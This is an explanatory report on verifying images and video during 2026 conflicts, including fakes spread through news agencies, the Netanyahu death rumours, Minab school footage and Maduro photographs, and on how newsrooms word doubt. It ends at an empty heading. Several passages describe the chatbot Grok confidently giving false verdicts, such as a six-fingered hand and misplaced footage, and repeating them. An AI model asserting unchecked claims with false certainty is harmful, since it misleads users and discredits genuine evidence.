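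War footage often reaches newsrooms as a poor copy, and enhancing it with AI can add false details. One widely shared picture showed a US pilot kneeling in front of a Kuwaiti man after parachuting from his jet. The pilot had only four fingers on each hand, and AFP found Google's SynthID watermark in the file. But a video showed the same scene, so the encounter was apparently real and someone had used AI to enhance a picture of it. Some outlets published the picture with its invented detail, a mistake an editor might have made by relying on the video alone. An editor who relied only on the watermark might have dismissed a real event.

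### Fakes from a trusted supplier

Newsrooms generally treat pictures from established agencies as already checked, and German law generally allows this under a principle called the "agency privilege". *How fake images from Iran misled media outlets* (Baig and Kietzmann, 2026) describes what went wrong with pictures from SalamPix, an Iranian agency. SalamPix supplied them to the French agency Abaca Press, which passed them to other agencies, including ANP in the Netherlands and dpa Picture Alliance in Germany. Newsrooms then took them from those agencies' databases.

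In March 2026, ANP removed about 1,000 Iran-related photographs because it suspected that some had been manipulated with AI. The Dutch news service RTL Nieuws had used three of the fakes and Der Spiegel one. The German broadcaster DW also found SalamPix pictures in its articles, removed them all and added corrections.

Some of the fakes had obvious flaws. A picture of a supposed missile strike in Tehran showed meaningless writing on a wall and a car, and a gunman in a picture of the January protests wore two different shoes. But DW has received an average of 140,000 agency pictures a day in 2026, and looking at each for one second would take almost 39 hours. A newsroom can realistically examine only the pictures it intends to publish. When a picture has passed through several agencies, the picture desk can ask who took it and request the original file.

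Rejecting everything that came by the same route would also have been a mistake. Abaca also distributed authentic photographs by Erfan Kouchari of a strike on Niloofar Square in Tehran, though people soon accused him of faking them.

### The Netanyahu videos

Rumours of Netanyahu's death began before anyone claimed to see six fingers on his hand. Tuquero (2026), in *A narrative that Netanyahu died spread widely on social media*, traces them to 9 March, when people claimed that Iranian missiles had killed his brother. Two US envoys also cancelled a visit to Israel, and on 11 March Netanyahu missed a meeting of the military cabinet. A video posted that day, probably synthetic, showed a man who looked like him lying on rubble. When he gave a press conference on 12 March, some viewers already suspected he was dead.

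A low-resolution freeze-frame from a press conference seemed to show a sixth finger on Netanyahu's right hand, and one post about it drew nearly five million views. Fact-checkers went back to the full recording from Israel's Government Press Office, which showed five fingers on each hand. *Video Does NOT Show Netanyahu With Six Fingers On His Right Hand* (Thompson, 2026) attributes the extra finger to a shadow on the side of his hand. *Is The Israeli PM Alive?* (Chowdhury, 2026), written for the Indian fact-checking organisation BOOM, describes it as the natural bulge of the palm. Finding the original recording was quick enough for PolitiFact to publish its check the next day.

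Grok, the chatbot built into X, gave the opposite answer. On 13 March it told a user that the hand clearly had six fingers and that a search had found no matching video from a mainstream outlet. But the Government Press Office had broadcast the press conference live, and Reuters and Bloomberg had reported on it. Two days later, according to the NE Herald, Grok attributed the sixth finger to an optical illusion. People on either side could therefore share a Grok reply that supported them.

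Netanyahu's team responded with more videos, and sceptics found something suspicious in each:

| Footage | Supposed sign of AI | More likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Press conference, 12 March | A sixth finger | Shadow or the shape of his palm |
| Café visit, posted 15 March | Coffee that didn't spill, stains that vanished, a till showing 2024 | Compression, a jump cut and a misread date |
| Meeting people outdoors, posted 16 March | A ring that disappeared | Compression or a low frame rate |
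| Live speech, in a clip posted 19 March | A shirt cuff that suddenly appeared | His sleeve moved when he extended his arm |

Netanyahu posted another video on 17 March with the US ambassador, Mike Huckabee, in which he again mentioned his five fingers. He also opened a press conference by telling reporters that he was alive, but DW's *Viral claims about Netanyahu's alleged death* (2026) reports that people kept insisting he was dead.

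The best evidence about the café video came from outside the file. The café posted its own pictures of the visit, and PolitiFact matched the beams and shelves in the video to footage of the interior from September 2025. The match showed where the video was filmed but not when, and a forger could have given a generator pictures of the real café. V.S. Subrahmanian and Marco Postiglione of Northwestern University found that the till in the video showed a date in 2026, not 2024 as claimed. The year alone wouldn't prove that Netanyahu was alive in mid-March, but the café's pictures of the visit supplied the missing evidence. To fake all of this, someone would have needed the café's cooperation as well as a good video generator.

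The live broadcasts were useful for a different reason, since viewers would have seen a synthetic speaker's mistakes before anyone could correct them. But the government controlled the feed, so someone who already believed in a cover-up could still dismiss it. Accounts from independent reporters in the room would have been harder to dismiss.

Forensic analysis mostly supported the café video's authenticity. GetReal Security, the detection company that Hany Farid co-founded, found no sign of AI in its picture or sound. BOOM also sent it to the Deepfakes Rapid Response Force, and three teams concluded that it was very likely authentic. Some of their tools had flagged pixels around the coffee cup, which the teams attributed to the contrast between the cup and Netanyahu's jacket. They thought a phone's portrait mode had probably blurred the background. Subrahmanian and Postiglione's detection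 scores were mixed, so their reading of the till was more useful.

Each new video gave sceptics more frames to search. If a genuine, compressed clip has a 50% chance of containing something that looks strange, four such clips have a 94% chance of containing at least one oddity. Each video also addressed only the previous objection. Holding up five fingers addressed the claim about six fingers, but good generators now draw five fingers too, so the gesture couldn't show that the new clip was real.

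Tal Hagin, an analyst who investigates such footage, told BOOM that people were starting with a conclusion and looking for evidence to fit it. When fact-checkers disproved one supposed sign of fakery, believers moved to another without reconsidering the rest. Grok labeled the café video a deepfake, and X users wrote Community Notes, which add context to posts, calling the outdoor video fake because of the ring. Posting the unedited café footage might have removed some of the oddities, such as the vanishing stains, but it would not have helped with people who treated every blur as proof.

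### Detector results as propaganda

People shared Hive's 96.9% score for the café video as proof of the rumour that Netanyahu had died. Blachez and colleagues suggest that the score resulted from a filter or light edit that had slightly blurred the background, which is close to the Force's theory about portrait mode. Chopra reports that other tools gave the opposite result, but a screenshot of Hive's score doesn't show those results.

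This makes it easy to find a tool that will call a genuine clip fake. Suppose someone runs the clip through five tools, each with a false-positive rate of 13%, the combined rate for still images in NewsGuard's audit. If the tools' errors are independent, at least one will flag the clip about half the time. A journalist who receives a screenshot of such a result should ask which other tools the sender tried, then test the best available copy of the clip herself. The screenshot may also be forged.

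Supposed forensic images can be just as misleading. After the strike on Niloofar Square, people circulated "heatmaps", coloured overlays said to mark the synthetic parts of Kouchari's photographs. According to Tech Policy Press, people can produce this kind of false evidence by inventing the overlay, using a flawed method, or steering a tool towards the answer they want. Kouchari worked for a state-affiliated Iranian news agency, which was a good reason to check his pictures carefully but not evidence that he had faked them.

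The New York Times faced a similar accusation over a photograph of a huge crowd in Tehran celebrating the choice of Mojtaba Khamenei as supreme leader. An X account called the "Empirical Research and Forecasting Institute" cited a "uniform noise texture across the crowd" as a sign of manipulation, according to TheWrap's *New York Times Defends Tehran Square Image After Allegations of AI Manipulation*. Cameras and compression can also make noise look uniform, so this would prove little even if it were true. The picture was authentic, and PolitiFact notes that a photojournalist had taken it. A newspaper accused this way can produce the photographer's original file and the frames taken just before and after it, which are much stronger evidence than a heatmap of its own.

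### The school in Minab

On the morning of 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The building had once been part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard base. Girls and boys had classes on separate floors, though many reports call it a girls' school. IranWire notes that official accounts also called it one until after the funeral, which made the later news of male victims confusing.

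Videos of the wreckage soon appeared on Telegram, and a viral post claimed one showed a 2014 attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan. DW's *Debunking social media claims about the Iran war* (2026) found the footage was genuine and that material from Peshawar looked entirely different. Grok had also wrongly linked the Minab footage to Peshawar. When users asked it about a real picture that RTVE and other outlets had published, it placed the scene in Kabul in 2021 and repeated the mistake for hours. People then accused the outlets of using a fake.

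Such accusations predate this war. When Israel struck Tehran in June 2025, the Iranian fact-checkers at Factnameh expected the usual old pictures presented as new, but at first found none. They wrote for EDMO that people were instead calling authentic photographs fake, including one of a body in rubble that some said came from Syria. AFP's *Grok, is that Gaza?* describes how a chatbot's mistake about a photograph from Gaza led people to accuse the French newspaper Libération of manipulation. A reporter can reasonably ask anyone who claims that footage is old for a link to the earlier version.

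Geolocation showed that the Minab footage was real. Journalists from several European broadcasters matched witnesses' videos to satellite images and to Farsi signs on two nearby Revolutionary Guard buildings. Misbar's *Investigating Israeli Claims of an Iranian Missile Strike on Minab School* (2026) and the conflict-monitoring group Airwars (2026) give coordinates for the school that are less than five metres apart. Reuters' *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence* compares verified videos from after the strike with a 2025 archived copy of the school's website, which showed pupils in the same yard. The archived copy predates the strike, so it could not have been created in response.

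### Fabricated pictures of a real attack

People also circulated synthetic pictures of the attack's aftermath, including one of mourners beside wrapped bodies. Dawn's *Viral photo of funeral for girls killed in Israeli strike* (2026) reports that a reverse image search found no credible outlet using it, and that the framed photographs beside two bodies were identical. Atkinson's *AI clips, old footage add to Iran war misinformation* (2026) traces what appears to be the same picture to an X user who admitted it was AI-generated and said he had shared it "symbolically". The picture also didn't match Al Jazeera's footage of the funeral, which thousands attended in a public square.

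A SynthID check identified the embassy's schoolbag image as a product of Google's AI. AFP found that a picture of a bloodied backpack on an official Iranian account was very likely AI-generated as well. Some people didn't mind, including a Reddit user who wrote, "Likely AI edited, but the meaning is real." But a fake can give people who deny the attack an easy example, and checking it takes time away from verifying genuine footage. Months later, before the football World Cup in June, a synthetic picture showed an Iranian player holding a pink school bag, although real photographs from March showed the team holding bags in memory of the victims. Full Fact's *Viral image of Iran footballer holding pink school bag is AI* found an OpenAI watermark in the synthetic picture.

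### Who fired the missiles

On the day of the strike, an X account called "Throwback Iran" posted a picture of what it said was the failed Iranian missile that had hit the school. The post drew more than 1.4 million views. In *Images of alleged IRGC missile on Minab's school*, Thai PBS Verify pointed out snow-capped mountains, which don't fit Minab, and identified a building as the Ava Dental Clinic in Zanjan. Misbar also located the picture in Zanjan, in north-western Iran, more than 1,300 kilometres from the school. The picture may well have been a genuine photograph of a missile, so passing a test for AI generation could have made the false claim look more credible.

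Locating the picture removed one piece of evidence for the failed-missile theory, but an Iranian missile could still have hit the school. The pattern of damage was better evidence against the theory. Reuters found signs of at least seven explosions along a line about 325 metres long, covering the school and buildings in the base, and no other strikes within five kilometres between 28 February and 2 March. A single stray missile can't explain that pattern. Human Rights Watch (2026) also concluded that the attackers had used accurate guided munitions.

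On 8 March, the semi-official Iranian news agency Mehr published a video of a missile hitting a building on the base. Mehr's link to the Iranian authorities was a reason for caution, so Reuters compared the video with footage of the aftermath and with satellite images from that morning, when the buildings were still intact. It then showed the video to five munitions experts. Four said the weapon was probably a Tomahawk, a US-made cruise missile, and the fifth thought it was a glide bomb. The video doesn't show the strike on the school itself, though smoke was already rising in the background.

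The state-controlled Tehran Times then published photographs of supposed missile remnants from the school. Farid found no evidence of AI generation or manipulation, and two of the parts matched remnants of other Tomahawks. But Reuters couldn't confirm that the remnants were found at the school.

Trump said Iran might have Tomahawks too, though no US official offered evidence of this. Two days later, The Intercept's *Pentagon Report* (2026) cited two US officials who said the military had preliminarily found the United States responsible. Sources have since said the military relied on outdated intelligence when it attacked the base. Misbar's coordinates have proved more accurate than its early suggestion that the attackers might have been aiming at a drone runway less than a kilometre away.

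In late June, Trump still said, "I don't think it was us". He could deny responsibility without calling any footage fake, and authenticating the videos couldn't settle that dispute. In September, UN investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. They had used satellite images, videos and dozens of interviews, but Iran refused them unhindered access and answered only about a quarter of their requests for information. Yeung (2026) reports in *Deadly US strike on Iran school may have been a war crime* that a State Department official dismissed the UN report as not credible, and that the Pentagon had not published its own investigation.

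### Counting the dead at Minab

The reported death toll changed several times:

| Source | Date | Deaths reported |
|---|---|---|
| Governor of Minab | Hours after the strike | 51 students |
| Iran's education ministry | 1 March | 149 students |
| Iranian authorities at the funeral | 3 March | 168 |
| Iranian Red Crescent, cited by Reuters | March | 175 |
| Minab's prosecutor | 9 April | 156, including 120 students |
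| Airwars | Updated 8 October | At least 157, including 123 children |

These figures don't all cover the same deaths. Reuters describes the 175 as people killed in Minab that day, which may include deaths outside the school. The prosecutor's total replaced the earlier 168 and includes a six-month-old fetus, teachers, parents, a bus driver and a technician from the clinic next door. According to an Iranian parliamentary spokesman, the explosions left about 40% of the bodies unidentifiable at first, and many families had to wait for DNA tests.

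Because the prosecutor's list came from a government official, Airwars looked for independent sources for the names. It took months to identify all 157 people in its minimum count by name, partly because Iran published no list of the dead at first and families feared punishment for talking. The Associated Press reports Airwars's upper estimate as 168. Amnesty International (2026) had analysed 28 videos and 30 photographs by mid-March but couldn't speak directly to witnesses or victims' families. Investigators could confirm from footage that the building had collapsed, but not reliably count the people inside.

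### The Al-Ahli hospital explosion

Bystanders' videos of the explosion at Gaza City's Al-Ahli Arab Hospital complex on 17 October 2023 were genuine. They showed flames in the grounds, people using blankets as stretchers, and burnt cars in a cratered car park, but not who was responsible. In the first hours, several news organisations, including The New York Times and CNN, cited a Gaza health ministry statement blaming an Israeli strike. According to Columbia Journalism Review, visual investigation teams then tried to establish the cause, but in several cases published inaccurate information or reached no conclusion.

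Some of their findings contradicted one another. The Associated Press and CNN changed their investigations, and The New York Times published an editors' note about its coverage on 23 October, six days after the explosion.

Genuine footage can support conflicting explanations when the cause is out of view. Suppose one night-time video shows a light crossing the sky, and a second shows an explosion a few seconds later. To connect them, investigators have to work out where each camera stood, which way it pointed and how closely the two clocks agreed. If they misjudge the first camera's direction by two degrees, they will misplace a light ten kilometres away by about 350 metres. Even with perfect measurements, the light and the explosion may be unrelated.

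In Minab, experts could see the missile's shape in a video, satellite images showed several hits, and US officials later described the military's findings. The bystanders' videos from Al-Ahli contained no evidence that direct, so an editor could have authenticated them on the first night and still not known who had caused the explosion.

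## Deciding whether to publish and how to word doubt

Editors often have to decide what to do with a recording before the checks are complete. Suppose the candidate's audio is now spreading online, two days before the vote. Nobody has found the original, one analyst found no sign of synthetic speech, and another could not reach a conclusion. The editor can hold the recording, publish it with its source and the doubt stated, publish a verdict with reasons, or report only that people disagree about it. Each choice can go wrong:

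| Choice | If the recording is genuine | If the recording is fake |
|---|---|---|
| Hold it | Voters may not hear it in time, and the source may go elsewhere | The outlet has spread nothing, but a fake already online goes unanswered |
| Publish it with the doubt stated | Readers have the evidence, though some will dismiss it | The fake gains a larger audience, and copies circulate without the caveat |
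| Publish a verdict | A verdict of "fake" discredits real evidence | A verdict of "genuine" lends the outlet's reputation to a forgery |
| Report only the dispute | A false denial seems as credible as the recording | The candidate has to keep answering an invented accusation |

### Holding a recording or publishing it with doubt

The Associated Press's *Standards around generative AI* (Barrett), which Poynter reported on in August 2023, tells the agency's journalists not to use material if they have "any doubt at all" about its authenticity. A strict rule makes sense for an agency because its mistakes reach every client. Tow Center's *Amateur Footage*, a study of how newsrooms used pictures and video from the public, found that most newsrooms ran no further checks on what agencies sent them.

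Applied literally, the rule would also exclude a lot of genuine war footage. One producer told the Tow Center that an outlet could justify showing unverified videos of barrel bombs in Syria, with a warning, because other evidence showed that such bombings were happening all over the country. That is reasonable, but such a video adds little to what is already known, and if it turns out to show another place, people who deny the bombings will cite the mistake. The argument also doesn't apply to the candidate's audio, because that recording is the only evidence of the alleged payment.

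The decision also depends on how many people have already heard the recording. If only the editor has a copy, publishing would give it its first audience, and waiting does little harm unless the clip is genuine and the vote is close. If 100,000 people have heard it and the newsroom says nothing, they have only the posts about it to rely on. The editor could describe the clip without playing or linking to it. Readers would still learn of the accusation but wouldn't hear a convincing imitation of the candidate's voice.

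An editor who delays publishing a recording should write down what would change her mind, such as obtaining the original file or hearing from a second person who was in the room. She could also share the verification work with other newsrooms. Under First Draft's *CrossCheck Australia Guiding Principles*, partner newsrooms published a report only after several of them had agreed on the verification steps. That could catch one newsroom's mistake, but not if every partner relied on the same analyst, and it might take too long if a vote is two days away.

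Competition pushes newsrooms to publish sooner. Journalists told the Tow Center that they felt pressure to broadcast material before they had checked it, especially when a rival was already running it. But a senior AP editor said that being the last to get a story right was "not a dishonorable place to be".

### Publishing a verdict

When the evidence is good enough, a verdict helps readers most. PolitiFact gave its harshest rating, "Pants on Fire", to a group of pictures and videos, including a supposed photograph of DEA agents holding Nicolás Maduro. It cited Google's watermark and a post that readers could check, in which X user Ian Weber wrote on 5 January that he had made the picture with AI.

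A good verdict also includes facts that complicate it. Full Fact contrasted a fake picture with real images of Maduro arriving in the United States at night, when the people around him wore black jackets, not military fatigues. It also noted that daylight pictures from 5 January did show him beside people in military gear. A reader who later saw those pictures would have no reason to think Full Fact had missed them.

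A headline can claim more than the outlet knows. On 30 August 2026, photographs of Maduro in prison appeared on his official accounts. CBS News' *Nicolás Maduro shares photos from New York prison* (2026) treated them as his own. Newsroom Panama's *Official Accounts of Venezuela’s Nicolás Maduro, Publish Alleged Never-Before-Seen Images* (2026), apparently about the same pictures, promised "The Three Mistakes that Gave him Away" in its headline, but its summary made only the much weaker claim that experts and verification sites questioned their authenticity. If the photographs are the same, at least one of the two headlines misled readers.

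Editors can also be too cautious. Science Feedback's *Editorial standards*, written for checks of scientific claims, tells editors not to introduce uncertainty just to appear "balanced". The same applies when a politician calls a recording of his speech fake, but hundreds of people watched him give it. An outlet that reports only his denial and his opponents' reply withholds the fact that he gave the speech.

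*Does AI-generated content change editorial standards?*, by Steigenberger of the British press regulator IPSO, explains that the Editors' Code covers everything a publication prints, including AI material, whatever tools people used to make it. The Code includes a duty to take care over accuracy.

### Four ways of expressing doubt

The vaguest hedge is a general warning that AI fakes are common. It applies to every recording, so it can't help readers judge a particular one, and beside a genuine clip it may suggest that something is wrong. It does less harm after a specific finding. For example, Full Fact explained what was wrong with the Maduro picture, then ended its check by noting that misleading images often follow major events.

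"This could not be independently verified" is more specific, but readers can't tell from it whether reporters confirmed the street but not the date, or didn't check at all. Editors told the Tow Center that the phrase gave them some protection if the footage turned out to be manipulated or misattributed. Some also considered it honest, while others worried that it frustrated audiences and made careful checking look inadequate. The AP said it had abolished the phrase, and a BBC Trust report in 2013 advised against it, but other newsrooms used it routinely for footage from Syria.

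The BBC had come under pressure to express its doubts more clearly. Edward Mortimer, who reviewed its coverage of the Arab Spring, said the broadcaster owed it to audiences to make "absolutely clear how confident they are or not" about what it showed, according to Press Gazette. Ashwell, in *User-generated content now comes with cautions at the BBC*, reports that researchers at Loughborough University examined 171 broadcast news items containing footage from the public and found that 74% had no caveat about authenticity.

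*The BBC's best practices for verifying user-generated content* (Looney) includes one wording that the BBC gave its journalists for footage from Syria. It said that the BBC could not fully authenticate the footage but that, after additional checks, "it is believed to be genuine". This gives the audience a judgement but no way to assess the checks. A later script by the correspondent Ian Pannell was better. He said that a local activist had supplied the footage and dated it to the moment the shells landed. He also said that the BBC couldn't verify the images, but that different people had apparently filmed all the videos in his report on the same day.

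A third way is to repeat a denial without judging it. "The candidate says the recording is fake" is accurate if she said so, but readers can't tell from it whether she is right. It is more useful if the newsroom adds whether she offered any evidence and what reporters found when they checked it.

Newsrooms express doubt most informatively when they state what they checked, what they found and what they still don't know. After Maduro's capture, people shared a picture of a man in a car with a sack over his head and speculated that the man was Maduro. CBS News cited a 2023 Daily Mail article that identified him as Saddam Hussein, and added that CBS had not independently confirmed this. Readers could tell that only the identification of Saddam was in doubt, because a picture published in 2023 can't show an arrest in 2026.

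### The photograph Trump posted of Maduro

Shortly before his 11 a.m. press conference on 3 January 2026, President Trump posted a photograph that he said showed Maduro aboard the USS Iwo Jima. Maduro appeared to be wearing a grey tracksuit, a blindfold and shackles. CJR's *When to Publish News of War* (2026) says reporters "rushed to verify" the picture.

The New York Times published the photo that day. On 4 January, its director of photography, Meaghan Looram, explained the decision in "How The Times Assessed That Photo From Trump of Maduro in Handcuffs". Stephen F. Eisenman summarises and criticises her account in his CounterPunch essay, *On Seeing the Photo of Nicolás Maduro Aboard the U.S.S. Iwo Jima*.

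Two other pictures had reached the Times first, and editors rejected both as news photographs. One showed Maduro seated among servicemen in what looked like an aircraft with two rows of windows, and analysts could not match it to any aircraft they knew. The other was the picture with the DEA agents. Looram wrote that the newspaper has no foolproof way of telling whether a picture is AI-generated. On 4 January, the Times reproduced a pair of pictures, describing them as available from multiple unidentified online sources. This let readers see what editors had rejected without the newspaper presenting it as a record of the capture.

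The caution about the DEA picture was justified, since Weber said the next day that he had made it. Lead Stories' *This 'Official Photo' Of Maduro In U.S. Custody Can NOT Be Traced* (2026) examined what appears to be the aircraft picture. In the headline, Lead Stories said only that the image could not be traced to official channels, which is the most a failed search for the source can establish.

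Trump's photograph had problems too. It was of poor quality, possibly because someone had photographed a print or a screen, and it had obviously been cropped. The Times published it because Trump's endorsement would be news even if the picture were fake. Its editors could be sure that the president had posted the picture and made a claim about what it showed, but not that his claim was right. The headline of Looram's column called it "That Photo From Trump", which identified its source without confirming what it showed.

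The Daily Beast's *Trump Shares Bloodthirsty Picture of Blindfolded Maduro* also credited the picture to Trump and noticed the hasty cropping, but its opening sentence presented the picture as showing Maduro in US custody, which turned out to be correct. Eisenman writes that the photograph is by all accounts authentic and that a slightly larger version appeared elsewhere. By 16 January, Misbar (2026) had captioned a picture of Maduro from Trump's social network as verified.

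Maduro's clothes turned out to be a poor guide to whether a picture was genuine. The Times had noted that his outfits differed in the two pictures it rejected, but they also differ in genuine ones. He wore a grey tracksuit in Trump's photograph from the ship and a light blue jacket in later pictures. The DEA fake showed him in a blue jacket, so it resembled some of the later genuine photographs more closely than Trump's did.

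Eisenman thought publishing was reasonable but objected that a newspaper can't excuse spreading a false picture by saying the president would look foolish if the fake were exposed. Eisenman also objected that Looram discussed whether the photograph was real but not what it showed, a blindfolded prisoner with his ears covered, which Eisenman considers a form of torture. The Contrarian's *Split Screen*, by the filmmaker Azza Cohen, criticises Trump for posting the photograph and calls it "visual propaganda at its rawest". Global Voices' *Action images from Venezuela serve as political messaging and narrative control* (2026) quotes a professor who argues that no image in such a conflict is neutral. These objections would apply even if the Times had been certain the picture was authentic, and a newspaper can partly answer them by describing the prisoner's treatment in the caption and the story.

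Eisenman's first objection is harder to answer. If a president's endorsement is enough to get a doubtful picture into the newspaper, a president can get a fake published. Fortune (2026) reported later that month on concerns about the White House and other officials sharing AI-generated content, some of it unlabelled. The Times's reasoning is strongest when the official's decision to post the picture is important and the headline and caption both name him as the source. It would be dangerous to apply the same reasoning to the candidate's audio because her opponent had posted it. Any campaign could then get a forgery published by endorsing it.

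### The White House window video

In early September 2025, a video circulated showing someone throwing a black bag and a long white object out of an upstairs White House window. Bennett (2025), in *Trump Says Video of Object Tossed Out of Window Was 'Probably A.I.'*, reports for Time that a White House official said it showed a contractor doing "regular maintenance" while the president was away. Hours later, on 2 September, Trump told reporters that the video was "probably AI-generated" because the windows are armoured and don't open.

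An Associated Press report in Newsday (2025) gave more evidence. Hany Farid found no watermark, and he said the shadows were physically consistent and the flags showed none of the usual signs of AI. The report also cited Michelle Obama's 2015 complaint that the windows in the White House didn't open. That gives Trump's argument some support, but a contractor may be able to open a window that the residents can't. Trump also said that if something really bad happened, "maybe I'll have to just blame AI", which describes how someone might pursue the liar's dividend.

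The official's statement was the best evidence that the event had happened, because it explained who was at the window. It didn't explicitly say that the video was authentic, so "confirmed" slightly overstates it. The headlines handled this very differently:

- Political Wire's *Trump Says Bag Drop Video Is AI Generated* (2025) repeated the denial and dropped Trump's "probably". The item below it gave his reasons and left out the official's statement.
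- For Fox News, Bussey and Taylor (2025), in *Trump addresses bizarre viral video of mystery items tossed from White House*, used a neutral headline, but their first sentence said he had dismissed the video as fake.
- Fortune's headline, above an article by Smith (2025), in *Trump says the video of garbage bags*, included the denial and his remark about blaming AI. Readers had to open the article to learn that his staff had confirmed the video.
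- Newser's *Trump, WH Stories Differ on Items Tossed Out Window* (2025) reported only the disagreement.
- The Associated Press story by Price (2025), in *Trump says video showing items thrown from White House is AI*, ended its headline with "after his team indicates it's real". Time's ended in a similar way.
- ABC's headline, on a story by Inal, Looft and colleagues (2025), in *Trump calls video of bag thrown out of White House fake*, added that an official "reportedly suggests otherwise". Two hedges in three words make the statement sound flimsier than it was.
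- For the technology site eWeek, Crouse (2025), in *Trump Blames AI for Video His Staff Says Is Real*, put the conflict most plainly, though the staff had not quite said that.

Someone who read only Political Wire's headline would probably conclude that the video was fake, or at least that this was the latest news about it. The AP and Time headlines gave readers a reason to doubt the denial without presenting the video as genuine. The headline "Trump calls window video 'probably' AI after staff say it showed a contractor" would have been more exact and about as short.

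### Three versions of one report

The editor with the candidate's audio could write three very different reports from the same evidence. We can only predict what a hurried reader would take from each, but experimenters have tested similar wording on real audiences.

**Version one.** *Candidate says bribery recording is an AI fake.* "The candidate has dismissed a recording in which she appears to admit taking money from a contractor. She called it a malicious deepfake."

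Many readers would conclude that the recording is fake, because nobody in the report disputes that. Others would remember mainly the words "bribery recording". Neither group would know that analysts had examined the audio.

The second version has the headline "Candidate admits taking contractor's money in leaked recording" and reads, "In audio circulating online, the candidate says she accepted the payment. This newspaper could not independently verify the recording."

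The headline says the candidate took a bribe. The claim is withdrawn in the last sentence, but a hurried reader who sees the headline on a phone may never reach that sentence.

**Version three.** *Analysts can't yet say whether leaked recording of candidate is real.* "An anonymous account sent us 40 seconds of audio of what sounds like the candidate admitting she took money from a contractor. She says it is fake and has offered no evidence. One analyst found no sign of AI in the compressed copy, and another could not reach a conclusion. We have not identified who recorded it, and we have not found a longer version or any record of a payment."

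Readers should be able to tell from the headline alone that the question is open. "No proof that recording is real" and "No proof that recording is fake" would describe the same evidence, but the first would lean towards the candidate and the second against. Version three also repeats an accusation that may be false. The editor can defend that more easily if the clip has already spread widely than if most readers would first learn of it from her report.

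### Showing readers how the checks were done

Schellmann and colleagues note that many readers don't know how much editing and checking happens before publication. Some newsrooms now add a "How We Reported This" sidebar or link to the original documents. Schellmann and colleagues cite the Times's column on the Maduro photograph as a good example of openness, but suggest that such explanations might work better inside the articles. The column came out a day after the photograph, so some people who saw the picture will never have read the explanation.

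A sidebar can be very short. In its check on the Maduro fakes, EBU Spotlight took two sentences to explain that the fact-checkers had used a watermark detector and compared the agents' insignia and the aircraft with verified reports. A note on the candidate's audio could list who supplied the file, which copy the analysts heard, what each test could detect, and which searches found nothing. It should leave out raw detector scores and anything that might identify a confidential source.

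Schellmann and colleagues also want specialist teams to publish their methods step by step so smaller newsrooms can learn from them. They point out that independent creators often build trust by answering their audience's questions and responding to critics. A newsroom could do the same by giving readers an address where they can send evidence and updating the report with anything useful.

### Updating and correcting

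Suppose the person who recorded the candidate comes forward the day before the vote with the full six minutes. The voice is the candidate's, but she was quoting an accusation to deny it. The recording is therefore genuine, but the claim about it is false.

Version three needs a prominent update, because everything in it was accurate when the newspaper published it. Version two needs a correction, because its headline wrongly said the candidate had admitted taking money. Version one quoted her accurately, but the newspaper now has to report that her denial was wrong, even though she was innocent of the bribery. Calling all three changes "updates" would hide the mistake in version two.

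A useful correction note gives the date, says what the earlier version claimed, and explains what changed and why. The newspaper also has to change the headline, the caption and any social media posts, and tell outlets that republished the story. If it sent a phone alert with the original headline, it should send another with the correction. The New York Times took six days to publish an editors' note on its coverage of the Al-Ahli explosion. With the same delay, a correction to the story about the candidate would have appeared after the election.

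Sometimes an outlet has to withdraw a recording. Ashwell reports that the BBC's verification unit pulled footage that appeared to show a Syrian rebel being killed while trying to save a girl, after doubts arose about where and when it was filmed. An outlet that removes a published clip should leave a note in its place, since people may still have copies and, without an explanation, no reason to stop sharing them. If the only problem is an uncertain date, the outlet should say so in the note and not imply that the footage is synthetic.

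A correction also has to treat an image or recording separately from the claims published with it. In March 2026, Taiwanese outlets published an AI-generated image of Maduro with reports from unnamed sources that he was in distress in jail. Annie Lab (2026) found Google's watermark in the image, including the copy on Yahoo! News Taiwan, but said it could not verify the claims about his mental state. The outlets needed to correct the image and either find better sources for the claims or drop them.

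## What denials and hedged reports do to audiences

Even a false denial may help the candidate. Some voters might believe the recording is fake, and others might take the denial as a reason to stay loyal despite their doubts. Researchers study this by showing people a real scandal, varying the politician's response and comparing opinions afterwards. They have also tested several kinds of warning and caveat, though mostly on subjects other than disputed recordings.

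### False denials after text and video

*The Liar's Dividend* (Schiff, Schiff and Bueno, 2024) reports five experiments conducted with 15,287 American adults between February 2021 and November 2022. Participants read about or watched one of four real scandals, in which two Democrats and two Republicans, all out of office by then, had made insensitive or embarrassing remarks. In four of the experiments, some participants saw no response from the politician. Others read an invented statement that the story was false or, if they had watched a video, that it was a deepfake. One version emphasized how hard it has become to know what is true, and another blamed the politician's opponents. Participants then said whether they would support, defend, vote for or donate to the politician.

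In the two experiments that used both text and video, a false denial of a text report raised support for the politician by 0.15 to 0.24 standard deviations. A gain of 0.2 would move someone from the middle of the range past about 8% of the other participants. In the first experiment, 44% of people who read about a scandal and saw no response said they wouldn't support the politician, compared with 32% to 34% of those who also read a denial.

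Denials did much less against video. Three of the four comparisons showed no significant gain in support, but in November 2022 the statement blaming opponents raised it by 0.14 standard deviations. Schiff and colleagues offer several possible reasons. By then only 8% of participants said they hadn't heard of deepfakes, down from 22% in early 2021. The midterm elections had also just taken place, which may have made people more partisan, and the participants came from a different survey company. If awareness of deepfakes caused the gain, the effect has probably grown since, whereas an effect caused by partisanship around the midterms would come and go with elections.

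The wording of the denials may also explain part of the gap between text and video. A reader can believe a denial of a text report just by thinking that a reporter got something wrong, but to believe that a video is a deepfake, she has to think that someone made the effort to fake it.

The evidence that the denials worked by changing what people believed is less clear. In three of the experiments, the denials had no significant effect on belief in the scandal, but the question was ambiguous because "the story about the politician" could have meant the scandal or the denial. In the last experiment, the researchers asked whether the politician had really made the remark. Among people who saw no response, 44% believed so, compared with 36% and 35% of those who read the two kinds of denial.

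The remaining experiment compared three responses to a text report. Politicians who called the report misinformation got 0.10 standard deviations more support than those who apologised. Support for those who issued a plain denial, without mentioning misinformation, fell in between, and the researchers couldn't reliably distinguish it from either. Some of what people call the liar's dividend may therefore be the ordinary benefit of denying a report.

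WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes experiments from autumn 2020 with 5,724 people, who were more likely to doubt a scandal that reflected badly on their own party, whatever the evidence. But Schiff and colleagues found that denials of text reports also raised support among voters of the opposing party. Their support started so low that they typically moved from strong opposition to ordinary opposition.

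### Why a later experiment found a large gain for video

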